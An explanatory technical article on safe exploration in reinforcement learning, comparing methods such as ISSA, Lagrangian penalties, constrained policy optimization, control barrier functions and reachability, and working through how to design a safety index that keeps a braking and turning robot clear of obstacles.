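# Safe exploration with implicit safe sets, and the problem of systems that cannot be reset

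## What safe exploration asks for, and three meanings of "reset"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way without causing harm during the trials, especially irreversible harm. The problem is most serious for machines in the physical world, where a bad trial can wreck a robot or injure a person.

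Many methods, including the implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) from Carnegie Mellon University, try to keep the agent inside a set of safe states while it learns. A short version of ISSA appeared in 2021, and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version. ISSA tests candidate actions in a simulator and returns the simulator to its earlier state after each test, which is not possible with a real machine.

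### A robot that learns by trying

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room to a goal without hitting obstacles. The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at one moment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, train robots for this task, and their state contains the distance readings of a laser scanner, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's speed and turning rate. The action is what the robot does next, in this case how hard to accelerate or brake and how fast to turn. The reward is the score the robot gets at each step. Wang and colleagues give 10 points for reaching the goal, take away 10 for a collision, and at every other step give a small amount for progress towards the goal.

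The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it normally ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or runs out of time.

Suppose the robot has found a long way round a table and collects its 10 points every time. There may be a shorter way through the gap between the table and the wall, but the robot can only learn this from experience by driving into the gap, which may be too narrow. If it never tries anything new, it will repeat the detour forever, so it must sometimes take actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

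The penalty of 10 points does not solve this, because the robot receives it only after a crash and so has to hit walls to learn to avoid them. Crashes are harmless in a simulator, and Wang and colleagues found that allowing an extra one per episode even helps. Usual practice ends the episode at the first collision. When they ended it at the second instead, the simulated robot's final success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the room it had trained in, and from 74% to 80% in a new room. Those gains would not justify extra collisions between a real robot and real furniture, let alone people.

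### The problem as posed in 2016

Later AI work on safe exploration most often goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five ways machine learning systems can cause accidents. In some of the five, the designers have written down the wrong objective. In safe exploration, the objective may be right, and the harm comes from the learning. *Concrete Problems* describes exploration as "taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information" but that teach the agent about its environment. In a video game, the worst result is a lost score, but elsewhere a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it stuck for good. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

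Common exploration rules don't distinguish between these experiments. One of the simplest picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time, whatever that action is. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated rules could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random.

In simple cases, engineers could already prevent dangerous actions by hard-coding safeguards. A learning helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that takes over and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that it would work for something like a power grid. They sketched more general approaches, including bounded exploration. If even the worst action inside some region of states does only limited harm, or leaves time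 for a rescue, the agent can explore freely there. A small drone high above the ground is in such a region, but it is hard to know where the region ends.

### Safe at the end, safe on the way

A robot can crash ten thousand times during training and still end up with a policy that never crashes. Whether that counts as safe depends on which policies the safety requirement covers, because training produces a sequence of policies, each a small revision of the one before. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey by Zhao, He and colleagues from the ISSA group, separates methods that make only the last policy safe from methods that make every policy in the sequence safe. Safety during training requires more advance knowledge of the environment or more cautious exploration, and often some of both.

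The two kinds of safety also need separate measurements. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated rooms in which robots pursue goals among hazards. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei score the safety of the current policy by its average cost per episode, where a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. For the whole training run they use the cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps taken. They concede that a run that alternates between careful and reckless behavior can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

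Their benchmark also fixes what the agent has to satisfy. It must earn as much reward as it can subject to

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, E is the average over episodes and d is a limit that the designer picks. OpenAI's case for a limit of this sort, in the announcement *Safety Gym* (2019), runs through a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving becomes the best policy. With a limit on collisions, the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets the limit.

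But this limits only the average. If d is 1, a policy passes with nine episodes free of violations and a tenth in which the robot spends ten steps pressed against somebody's leg, because the average is exactly 1. A state-wise constraint rules out the tenth episode because it requires c_t = 0 at every step of every episode. Zhao and colleagues' survey gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, however many glasses it has handled safely before. Average limits are useful for quantities such as wear or energy consumption, where the total matters.

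In theory, setting d to zero closes the gap, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. But the gap remains for a method that learns what is costly by incurring the cost. In the ISSA experiments, Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero for two standard methods of this type, and both kept violating it.

### The safe set, and states already lost

A state-wise constraint divides all possible states into allowed and forbidden ones. The allowed ones form the safe set. To write it down, the user chooses a function φ₀ that takes a state x and returns a number, and the safe set is every x with φ₀(x) ≤ 0. For the robot,

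φ₀ = d_min − d,

where d is the distance from the robot's centre to the centre of the obstacle and d_min is at least the two radii added together. With a robot of radius 0.2 m and a round pillar of radius 0.3 m, d_min is 0.5 m. At a distance of 2 m, φ₀ is −1.5 and the state is safe. At 0.4 m, φ₀ is 0.1 and the robot is already touching the pillar. Where there are several obstacles, the largest of their φ₀ values decides.

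A safeguard needs its set to be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. This property is convenient because it reduces a guarantee about all future time to a check on a single step. If every step from inside the set ends inside the set, the system stays there forever.

The safe set usually lacks this property. The robot in the ISSA experiments can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s² and turn at no more than 4 radians per second. Suppose the robot is driving straight at a long wall at 2 m/s, with 0.3 m left before contact. It is touching nothing, so φ₀ = −0.3 and the state is in the safe set. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 2.5), which is 0.8 m at 2 m/s. Even if the robot brakes and turns as hard as it can, it moves about 0.41 m forward before it runs parallel to the wall. It therefore hits the wall about a sixth of a second later, whatever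 the policy picks.

Zhao and colleagues call such states inevitably unsafe. They lie inside the safe set, and the collision has not happened yet, but no action prevents it. The set worth defending is therefore smaller than the one the user wrote down. For a robot heading straight for a wall, and counting only on its brakes, it consists of the states with

d − d_min ≥ v²/5.

With 0.3 m to spare, the robot may approach at up to about 1.2 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the room it needs. ISSA defines its smaller set with a function called the safety index, which depends on both distance and speed of approach.

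Some researchers instead count an agent as safe if it never enters a state it cannot get back from. Ray and colleagues object that this forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones, such as a robot gluing two parts together as intended. A safe set avoids this problem because the user decides what counts as harm, but it protects only what the user thought of. If φ₀ covers the pillars and leaves out the cat, the robot could still hit the cat even with a perfect guarantee for the pillars. Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints just move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from task to task better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

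### Three things called a reset

The braking formula came from knowing how the robot moves. For a four-legged robot, or one pushing a box across a carpet, there may be no equation simple enough to solve, but engineers often have a simulator. It takes the current state x and an action u and returns the next state, f(x, u), without providing a formula for f. A function like this is called black-box dynamics. The simulator can be a physics engine or a neural network trained on recordings of the machine.

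With a black-box simulator, we find out whether braking or swerving keeps the robot off the wall by trying both from the same state. The first try changes the simulator's state, so we have to restore it before the second. The word "reset" is ambiguous here because researchers use it for three different operations.

An episode reset starts a new attempt. Wang and colleagues put the robot at a new random position and draw a new goal, and Safety Gym also rearranges the obstacles. Reinforcement learning assumes this kind of reset, which gives no control over where the agent starts. After an episode reset, the robot in front of the wall is somewhere else in the room, so the new attempt doesn't show whether it should have swerved.

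Restoring a state returns a simulator to the exact condition it was in at an earlier moment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate and stronger kind of access than ordinary episodes. What they call a local simulator lets the learner return to any state it has already visited, while a generative model lets it query any state and action. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, restore states to test whether a simulated robot can still escape a bad state. They save positions, velocities and the engine's stored data on contacts between objects, search for an escape, and then load everything back so that the search does not affect the original run.

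A physical reset returns a real machine and its surroundings to a usable condition. According to *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), this usually requires either people who watch and step in repeatedly or scripted routines that take long to write and break easily. In *CRONOS* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn with few resets, the arm returns to its starting position by itself, but a person has to put the objects back. Another approach, used in *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), is to train a second policy to do the reset. Unlike a simulator reset, none of these methods restores an exact earlier state. A cup goes back only roughly where it was, and a broken cup has to be replaced with a different one.

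Shaik and Venkataraman's results show how much an agent's record can depend on resets. They had a simulated arm push objects around a table and moved the goals progressively closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With episode resets, which on a real table would require a person to pick up the fallen object, it stayed at zero. When they added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach, the share without resets was also zero, so the failures came from the permanence of the fall rather than the difficulty of the task. Without resets, a one-in-a-thousand risk of a permanent trap at every step adds up to about an 18% chance of having fallen into one after 200 steps and over 99.99% after 10,000. An agent can avoid this only if its risk per step falls towards zero fast enough, and one of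 the methods they tested did end up with a policy that avoided the trap.

ISSA needs to be able to restore a state, but only the robot's current one. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues run the MuJoCo physics simulator forward with a candidate action, check the result, and return the simulator to its earlier state. Episode resets cannot replace this, however many there are, because they never bring the same state back on demand. A physical machine does not have to return to an earlier state if a simulator running beside it can load the machine's current state and predict its next one well. Zhao and colleagues leave open how accurate that prediction has to be, because their guarantees take the black-box simulator as given.

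## Choosing a way to keep a learning agent inside a safe set

Most methods for safe exploration work without a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Some learn from the agent's own safety violations, and others rely on recorded data or the robot's equations of motion. The choice for a given robot depends on what its designers know beforehand and whether they can accept violations during training.

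### Penalties that adjust to the cost

The right size for a fixed penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated very large penalties. With a weight of 5, it kept its penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

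Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They maximise

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

where d is the limit on the cost per episode and λ is the penalty weight. After each batch of episodes, the training program updates the weight:

λ ← max{0, λ + α × (average cost − d)}.

Here α is a small step size. If the limit d is 25, α is 0.005 and the current policy has an average cost of 75, λ rises by 0.25. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, and it decreases when the cost is below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian adds this scheme to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training policies.

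λ changes only in response to costs that have already occurred. It usually starts at or near zero, so safety has almost no effect on the first updates. In Achiam and colleagues' tests, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then its cost jumped. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

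Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed instead, computes a new penalty at every update. From episodes run with the current policy, it estimates how a small change to the network would alter the average reward and the average cost. It then picks the change that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under d. These estimates hold only for policies close to the current one, so CPO also caps the size of the change. Achiam and colleagues prove that

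cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

The cost is a discounted total in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. δ caps the change in policy, and ε is the largest difference in expected future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With typical settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 × ε. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.07.

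Estimation errors can push a policy over the limit, and CPO then makes a recovery update that only lowers the cost. Later methods in the same line still include this step, such as C-TRPO (2025), as described in *CSPO* (2026), and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024). A recovery step is useful, but the policy may already have caused harm before it runs.

Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept closer to the limit than an adjustable λ did, but Ray and colleagues found the opposite on 18 Safety Gym tasks. In their tests, the final policies from PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by 2.6% as much as those from plain PPO, and the final policies from CPO by 59% as much. PPO-Lagrangian also earned less reward, 24% of what plain PPO earned, compared with 78% for CPO. Ray and colleagues suspect that harder tasks made CPO's estimation errors worse. They had also left out a learned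 predictor of coming violations, which made up for most of those errors in the original experiments.

Neither method can prevent the first violations because, as Ray and colleagues write, standard methods of this kind "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps with d = 25, so even a run that met this limit exactly in every episode would contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

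### Measuring violations in training

For a state-wise constraint, the basic measure is the number of violations, which must be zero. When a method fails, the total and the cost rate do not show whether the agent crossed the edge of a forbidden zone many times or stayed deep inside it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, therefore propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a third of the training run. In their experiments, the average includes only the worst tenth of the batches.

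Five algorithms were tested in a simple environment where the reward draws the agent towards the centre of a forbidden circle. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On one of the harder levels, a Lagrangian method had the best EMCC in the last third of training, at 0.18, and SAC-LB had the worst, at 0.57. But SAC-LB had a better cost rate than the Lagrangian method, and the finished policies match that ranking. The Lagrangian agent cut straight through the forbidden zone at a cost of 9 per episode, while the SAC-LB agent had a cost of zero. Nine steps out of 50 is 0.18, so the good EMCC reflects a short crossing repeated in every episode. EMCC adds information about how long violations last, but it can't replace a count of unsafe steps.

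### A correction learned from recorded data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, aimed for zero violations throughout learning. They placed a safety layer behind the policy, which predicts the result of each nominal action and changes the action if necessary. The prediction is

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where s is the current state, a is the action and c is a measured quantity that must not exceed a limit C. For the robot, c can be φ₀, with C = 0. A small neural network computes g(s), which contains one number for each component of the action and gives the effect of that component on c. Because the prediction is linear in a, a formula gives the nearest action that meets the limit:

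m = max{0, (c(s) + g·a − C) / (g·g)}, safe action = a − m g.

Suppose the policy sets the robot's velocity directly, a step lasts 0.1 s and a pillar is 3 cm away. Then c is −0.03, and g is 0.1 for speed towards the pillar and 0 for sideways speed. The policy proposes 0.5 m/s towards the pillar, which would take the robot 2 cm too far. The formula gives m = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, which reduces the speed towards the pillar by 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

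To train the network, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They then trained policies to steer a simulated ball by setting its speed, and a spaceship by its thrust. They ran a test episode after every training episode, and with the safety layer, no test episode ended in a violation across ten runs of each of four tasks. Penalties for coming near the walls failed at all six margins they tried. The layer also sped up learning, and the spaceship learned to reach its target only with the layer in place. These test results do not cover the recording phase, in which an episode could end because the agent crossed the boundary. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant a cautious backup controller would take over at that point.

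The linear model suits the ball because the policy sets the ball's speed directly, so the ball stays put when the action is zero. But a robot with inertia keeps moving. If it coasts towards a wall at 2 m/s and the policy proposes zero acceleration, g·a is zero, so the model predicts no change in distance and the layer lets the action through.

Even a better prediction would not be enough if no safe action is left. Suppose the model did account for coasting, and the robot was moving at 2 m/s with 0.3 m to go. The next step leaves 0.1 m, which is allowed, so the layer changes nothing. In the following step, the robot would overshoot by 0.1 m. An acceleration of u shifts its position by only 0.005 × u metres in 0.1 s, so the formula gives a braking rate of 20 m/s². The robot can brake at only 2.5 m/s², so it crashes. Dalal and colleagues' proof assumes that a safe action exists. Their practical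 remedy is a margin, which for the spaceship was a twentieth of the corridor's width. The robot would need a margin of 0.8 m to stop from 2 m/s.

The proof also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time, so a correction away from one pillar could push the robot into another, though Dalal and colleagues saw no such trouble near corners. Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well the layer performs. When Dalal's team recorded data with one random action held for a whole episode, the network's predictions became more accurate, but the layer performed worse.

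### Safeguards computed from known equations

With the equations of motion, engineers can include coasting and the limits of the brakes from the start. For many machines the equations have the form

ẋ = A(x) + B(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, A(x) is the change with no action and B(x)u is the effect of the action u. Such dynamics are called control-affine. A(x) and B(x) may be complicated functions of the state, but for a given state, doubling the action doubles its effect.

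The safeguard then needs a safety index φ, which is at most zero in the states the safeguard must keep the system in. With control-affine dynamics, the rate of change of φ is also affine in the action, so a limit on how fast φ can rise becomes an inequality a·u ≤ b, where a and b depend only on the state. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space. For a robot that can brake and turn, these are the combinations of braking and turning on one side of a straight line.

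The robot driving straight at a wall shows how this works. Braking can save it as long as d − d_min ≥ v²/5, so a suitable index is

φ = d_min − d + v²/5.

With acceleration u, φ changes at the rate v(1 + 0.4u). When φ is zero it must not rise, so u must be at most −2.5, which is full braking.

Two widely used methods differ in what they require while φ is negative. Control barrier functions, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) surveys, limit how fast φ may rise, in a simple version to −κφ, where κ is a positive constant. The safe set algorithm, which Liu and Tomizuka published in 2014 and on which ISSA builds, requires nothing until φ reaches zero, then requires it to fall at a fixed rate. At 1 m/s and 1 m from the wall, φ is −0.8. With κ = 1 per second, the barrier function already requires u ≤ −0.5, which is gentle braking. The safe set algorithm does not restrict the policy until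 0.2 m remain. According to Wei and Liu, both belong to a larger family of methods that keep the value of a danger function low.

To choose an action, the safeguard solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear limits to respect:

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to a·u ≤ b and the limits of the motors and brakes.

If the nominal action is already in the half-space, the quadratic program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the program returns the closest point on the boundary line, as long as that point is within the motor limits. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach for control barrier functions, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. If the equations are right and the program always has a solution, the defended set is forward invariant from the first step of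 training, however bad the policy is.

The program does not always have a solution. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Liu and Tomizuka showed that a safe action always exists if actions can be arbitrarily large. Real motors and brakes have limits, and Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that these limits can conflict with the safety condition. At 2 m/s with 0.3 m left, φ is 0.5, and lowering it would take braking harder than 2.5 m/s². The solver reports that no action qualifies, so the failure is visible, but too late to keep the robot safe.

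A safeguard that works as intended can still get the robot stuck. If the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy drives straight toward the goal, the correction removes the forward motion and adds no sideways motion, so the robot may stop in front of the pillar permanently. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a controller that would reach its target from any starting state may no longer do so once a safeguard is added. The safeguard can create new resting points, some of which attract the system from nearby states. During training, getting stuck appears as lost reward, without any safety violation.

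Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set to keep the robot inside, so engineers don't have to guess an index. For each state, it finds the highest value of φ₀ that the robot would later reach under the best possible controller. The states where this value is at most zero form the largest set that a controller can keep the robot inside. The drawback is that the computation solves an equation over a grid of states, as Ganai, Gong and colleagues describe in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With 100 grid points per variable, a robot described by two position coordinates, heading and speed needs 100 million points. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot has 32 state variables and would need 10⁶⁴. Barrier functions avoid the grid, but they usually keep the robot inside a smaller set, and there is no systematic way to find one for a general nonlinear system.

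Lyapunov methods use a function of the state that never increases as the system moves. Engineers normally use such a function to prove that a system settles down, but it also defines a safe region, because if its value starts below some level, it stays there. Zhao and colleagues note that an early application to reinforcement learning, by Berkenkamp and colleagues in 2017, needed explicit equations for the system. A later method by Chow and colleagues learns the function during training and replaces it with a linear approximation. Both steps introduce errors, so the method can't guarantee zero violations.

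### Safeguards that only query the dynamics

For a robot without usable equations, ISSA keeps the safety index but has no half-space to work with. It passes a candidate action u to the black-box dynamics f and accepts the action if

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where η is the decrease demanded per step when φ is above zero. Each query answers yes or no for a single action, so ISSA has to search for a safe one near the nominal action. The safe action set can have any shape and can even consist of separate pieces.

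Zhao and colleagues prove that the search succeeds as long as the safe action set has some width in every direction. The index in the wall example doesn't meet this condition, because when it reaches zero, full braking is the only safe action, and a search that samples actions could miss it. ISSA therefore needs an index that leaves a wider range of safe actions. To design one, engineers must know the limits on the robot's speed, acceleration and turning rate relative to the obstacles. The proofs cover round robots and round obstacles on a flat floor, with no randomness in the dynamics. If f is wrong, the safeguard may, without warning, allow an action that causes a collision.

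Queries also differ from learning about a black box through ordinary episodes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses shields, which are safeguards for systems that can be described with a finite number of states. Its example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay in position for at least three steps after each change. Up to 2 litres can flow in per step while the valve is open, so opening it at 95 litres could fill the tank before the valve can close again. A shield with a correct model of the tank blocks this. Waga and colleagues instead learn the model from the agent's runs during training. Their shield allows actions the agent has never tried, because blocking them all would stop the learning. In their experiments it greatly reduced harmful events, but it can't rule them out.

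### Which method to use

If violations during training are harmless, PPO-Lagrangian is an easy choice because it needs no knowledge of the robot. If violations are harmful, the choice depends mostly on what model of the robot is available. Reachability suits a robot with reliable equations and only a few state variables, and a quadratic program suits one with more state variables and control-affine dynamics. ISSA is an option for engineers who have a good simulator but no equations. The guarantees in the table hold only if the knowledge in the second column is correct.

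| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Guarantee | Violations in training | Must a simulator restore states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Cost signal and limit | None during training | Yes, from the start | No |
| Constrained policy optimization | Cost signal, limit and a starting policy that meets it | Bound on average cost after each update, often too loose to help | Yes | No |
| Learned safety layer | Recorded transitions with varied actions | Safe next step if the linear model is accurate, a safe action exists and only one constraint matters | None in the published test episodes, but possible while recording data | No |
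| Control barrier functions and safe set algorithm | Control-affine equations, action limits and a suitable index | Forward invariance while the quadratic program has a solution | None | No |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Full equations with few state variables | Forward invariance of the largest set that can be defended | None | No |
| Lyapunov methods with known equations | Full equations and a Lyapunov function | Forward invariance of the region below a chosen level | None | No |
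| Shield learned during training | Definition of harmful events | None | Fewer than without a shield | No |
| ISSA | Black-box dynamics and limits on relative speed, acceleration and turning | Forward invariance for collision avoidance on a flat floor | None | Yes, the current state, unless the dynamics function accepts any state as input |

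## Designing a safety index that always leaves a safe action

ISSA looks for an action that keeps the safety index φ within its limit, and the search fails if no such action exists. The designers therefore have to choose φ before training so that every state the robot can reach has at least one such action.

### Why distance alone fails

The simplest index would be the user's own function, φ₀ = d_min − d. For example, a robot might be driving at 2 m/s towards a pillar, able to brake at 4 m/s² and required to keep its centre at least d_min = 0.5 m from the pillar's centre. In 0.01 s the robot gets 2 cm closer, and full braking reduces that by only 0.2 mm. If φ₀ has already reached its limit, it rises during this step whatever the robot does, so no action counts as safe.

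Braking changes the speed at once, but it changes the distance only later, as the car travels at the lower speed. Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023) show this with derivatives in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*. The rate of change of the distance does not depend on the acceleration, so a limit on that rate cannot restrict the acceleration.

Zhao and colleagues checked this in Safety Gym by picking an unsafe state at random and computing how each combination of driving and turning would change the index. With φ = σ + d_min − d, where σ is a small margin, every combination raised the index, so the safe action set was empty. When they added the speed of approach to the index, some combinations lowered it. They tested only one state, which is not enough to tell how often the distance index fails, but the calculation above applies whenever a robot is too close and approaching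 too fast to stop within one step.

### The general form

A usable index has to include rates of change. The safe set algorithm of Liu and Tomizuka uses the form

φ = φ₀* + k₁φ₀′ + k₂φ₀″ + … + k_mφ₀^(m),

where φ₀′ is the rate of change of φ₀, φ₀″ is the rate of change of φ₀′, and so on. The weights k₁ to k_m are positive numbers that the designer picks. The form comes with three conditions.

The number of derivatives depends on what the motors control, because differentiating the last term once more has to bring in the action. For a robot that controls its acceleration, one derivative is enough, since φ₀′ contains the speed and the rate of change of speed is the acceleration. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, the action set the simulated ball's speed directly, and for such a system φ₀ alone would be enough.

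The weights must not let the system overshoot. Formally, all solutions s of the equation

1 + k₁s + … + k_m s^m = 0

have to be negative real numbers. With one weight the only solution is −1/k₁, so any positive k₁ works. If the safeguard then holds φ at zero, φ₀ shrinks towards zero in proportion to e^(−t/k₁) and never crosses it. With two weights, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1 give complex solutions, and φ₀ would swing past zero, into the obstacle, before it settled. The values k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 avoid this. Chen and colleagues build the weights by multiplying out (1 + a₁s)(1 + a₂s)… with positive numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, which satisfies the condition automatically.

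Finally, the designer may replace φ₀ with another function φ₀* as long as both are at most zero in the same states. For example, d_min² − d² can replace d_min − d. This keeps the boundary in place but changes how steeply φ rises near it.

The safeguard is meant to keep the system in states where both φ and φ₀ are at most zero. Both conditions are needed because φ can be negative when a robot overlaps the pillar but is backing out quickly. Chen and colleagues note that Liu and Tomizuka's proof of forward invariance relied on an unproved assumption about unreachable states, and they give a proof without it. With either proof, forward invariance holds only if a safe action exists.

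### The index for a robot on a flat floor

For collision avoidance, Zhao and colleagues use

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k × (rate of change of d).

If there are several obstacles, each has its own φ with the same σ, n and k, and the largest value is used. When the robot approaches an obstacle, the rate of change of d is negative, so the last term raises φ.

The parameter k sets how strongly φ depends on the speed of approach. If n is 1, k is a time in seconds, and the robot has to stay far enough away that another k seconds at its current speed would not close the gap. For a given k, a larger exponent n in the distance term makes φ stricter at short range and more tolerant at long range.

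The margin σ ensures that a robot at the edge of the safe set is moving away from the hazard. At d = d_min the distance terms cancel, so φ ≤ 0 requires the distance to grow at a rate of at least σ/k. With σ = 0.05 and k = 0.5, that minimum is 0.1 m/s.

### Deriving the design rule

Let v be the robot's speed and α the angle between its heading and the line to the obstacle's centre. At α = 0 it drives straight at the obstacle, and at 180° it drives directly away. Its acceleration is a, which is negative when it brakes, and w is the rate at which α changes. Zhao and colleagues define all of these relative to the obstacle. The distance then changes at the rate −v cos α, and this rate itself changes at

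−a cos α + v w sin α.

Putting both into the index gives

rate of change of φ = n dⁿ⁻¹ v cos α + k a cos α − k v w sin α.

When the robot is approaching the obstacle, the first term is positive and pushes φ up. Braking makes the second term negative, and turning away from the obstacle makes the third negative. The rule sets η, the required decrease per step, to zero and assumes extremely short steps, so a safe action only has to keep φ from rising whenever φ is at or above zero.

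If the robot is standing still or moving away, it can leave its speed and α unchanged, and φ does not rise. If it is approaching, we can divide by k v cos α, which is positive, and the requirement becomes

−a/v + w tan α ≥ n dⁿ⁻¹/k.

The left side is largest when the robot brakes fully, with a = a_min, and turns away as fast as it can. The designer has to make sure that this is enough even in the worst state:

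- Turning helps least when the robot is heading straight for the obstacle, because tan α is then zero.
- Braking helps least at top speed, because −a_min/v is smallest at v = v_max.
- For n of 1 or more, the right side is largest when d is as large as it can be while φ is still at or above zero. At that point dⁿ = σ + d_minⁿ + k v cos α, which is again largest head-on and at top speed.

The three worst cases coincide, so a single inequality covers every state:

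n (σ + d_minⁿ + k v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max.

This rule does not depend on turning. A robot that can only brake can meet it, and so can one that can turn on the spot, although turning often gives the robot more choice. At 2 m/s, with n = 1, k = 0.5 and α = 45°, the robot can keep φ from rising without braking if α grows by at least 2 radians per second.

### What the rule costs

With n = 1, the power in the rule equals 1 and the rule shrinks to k ≥ v_max/(−a_min). For the robot above, with a top speed of 2 m/s and brakes of 4 m/s², k has to be at least 0.5. Take σ = 0.05 m. When the robot heads straight for the pillar at top speed, φ reaches zero at

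d = 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.55 m

from the pillar's centre. Stopping from 2 m/s takes only 0.5 m, so the robot could have kept going until it was 1 m from the centre.

The extra distance arises because the allowed speed falls linearly as the gap shrinks, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. With the smallest permitted k, the term k × v_max equals v_max²/(−a_min), which is twice the stopping distance from v_max. A robot that follows the boundary φ = 0 brakes fully only at the start, and the gentler braking afterwards takes up more room. By the time it has slowed to 1 m/s, it brakes at only 2 m/s².

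A larger n makes this worse here. With n = 2 and σ = 0.05 m², the rule becomes

2 √(0.3 + 2k) / k ≤ 2,

which requires k ≥ 2.14. The safeguard then intervenes 2.14 m from the centre. If the designer kept k at 0.5, φ would reach zero later, at 1.14 m, but full braking could not stop it from rising. The robot would have enough room to stop and still no action that passes. Zhao and colleagues accordingly advise choosing n first and then raising k until the rule holds. In their Safety Gym training runs they used n = 1.

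Raising k beyond the minimum multiplies the effect of braking and turning on φ without changing the term that pushes φ up, so more actions become safe. The drawback is that the safeguard intervenes earlier. The table shows both effects for the example robot with n = 1 and σ = 0.05 m.

| k (seconds) | Accelerations that pass, head-on at 2 m/s without turning | Distance from the centre at which φ reaches zero at 2 m/s | Highest approach speed allowed 1 m from the centre |
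|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 m/s² only | 1.55 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.6 | −4 to −3.3 m/s² | 1.75 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 1 | −4 to −2 m/s² | 2.55 m | 0.45 m/s |
| 2 | −4 to −1 m/s² | 4.55 m | 0.23 m/s |

With full braking, the robot could safely travel at 2 m/s when it is 1 m from the centre, so even the smallest k more than halves its speed there. A robot that must slow down near obstacles reaches fewer goals. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, raising k from 0.25 to 5 in an index with n = 2 enlarged the set of safe actions at their sampled unsafe state. But in a room with four hazards, the average reward fell as k rose.

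They conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state, but a slightly larger k is safer. At exactly 0.5, full braking is the only acceleration that passes in the worst case, which is too narrow a target for ISSA's search. A k of 0.6 allows a wider range of accelerations and moves the point of intervention by only 20 cm.

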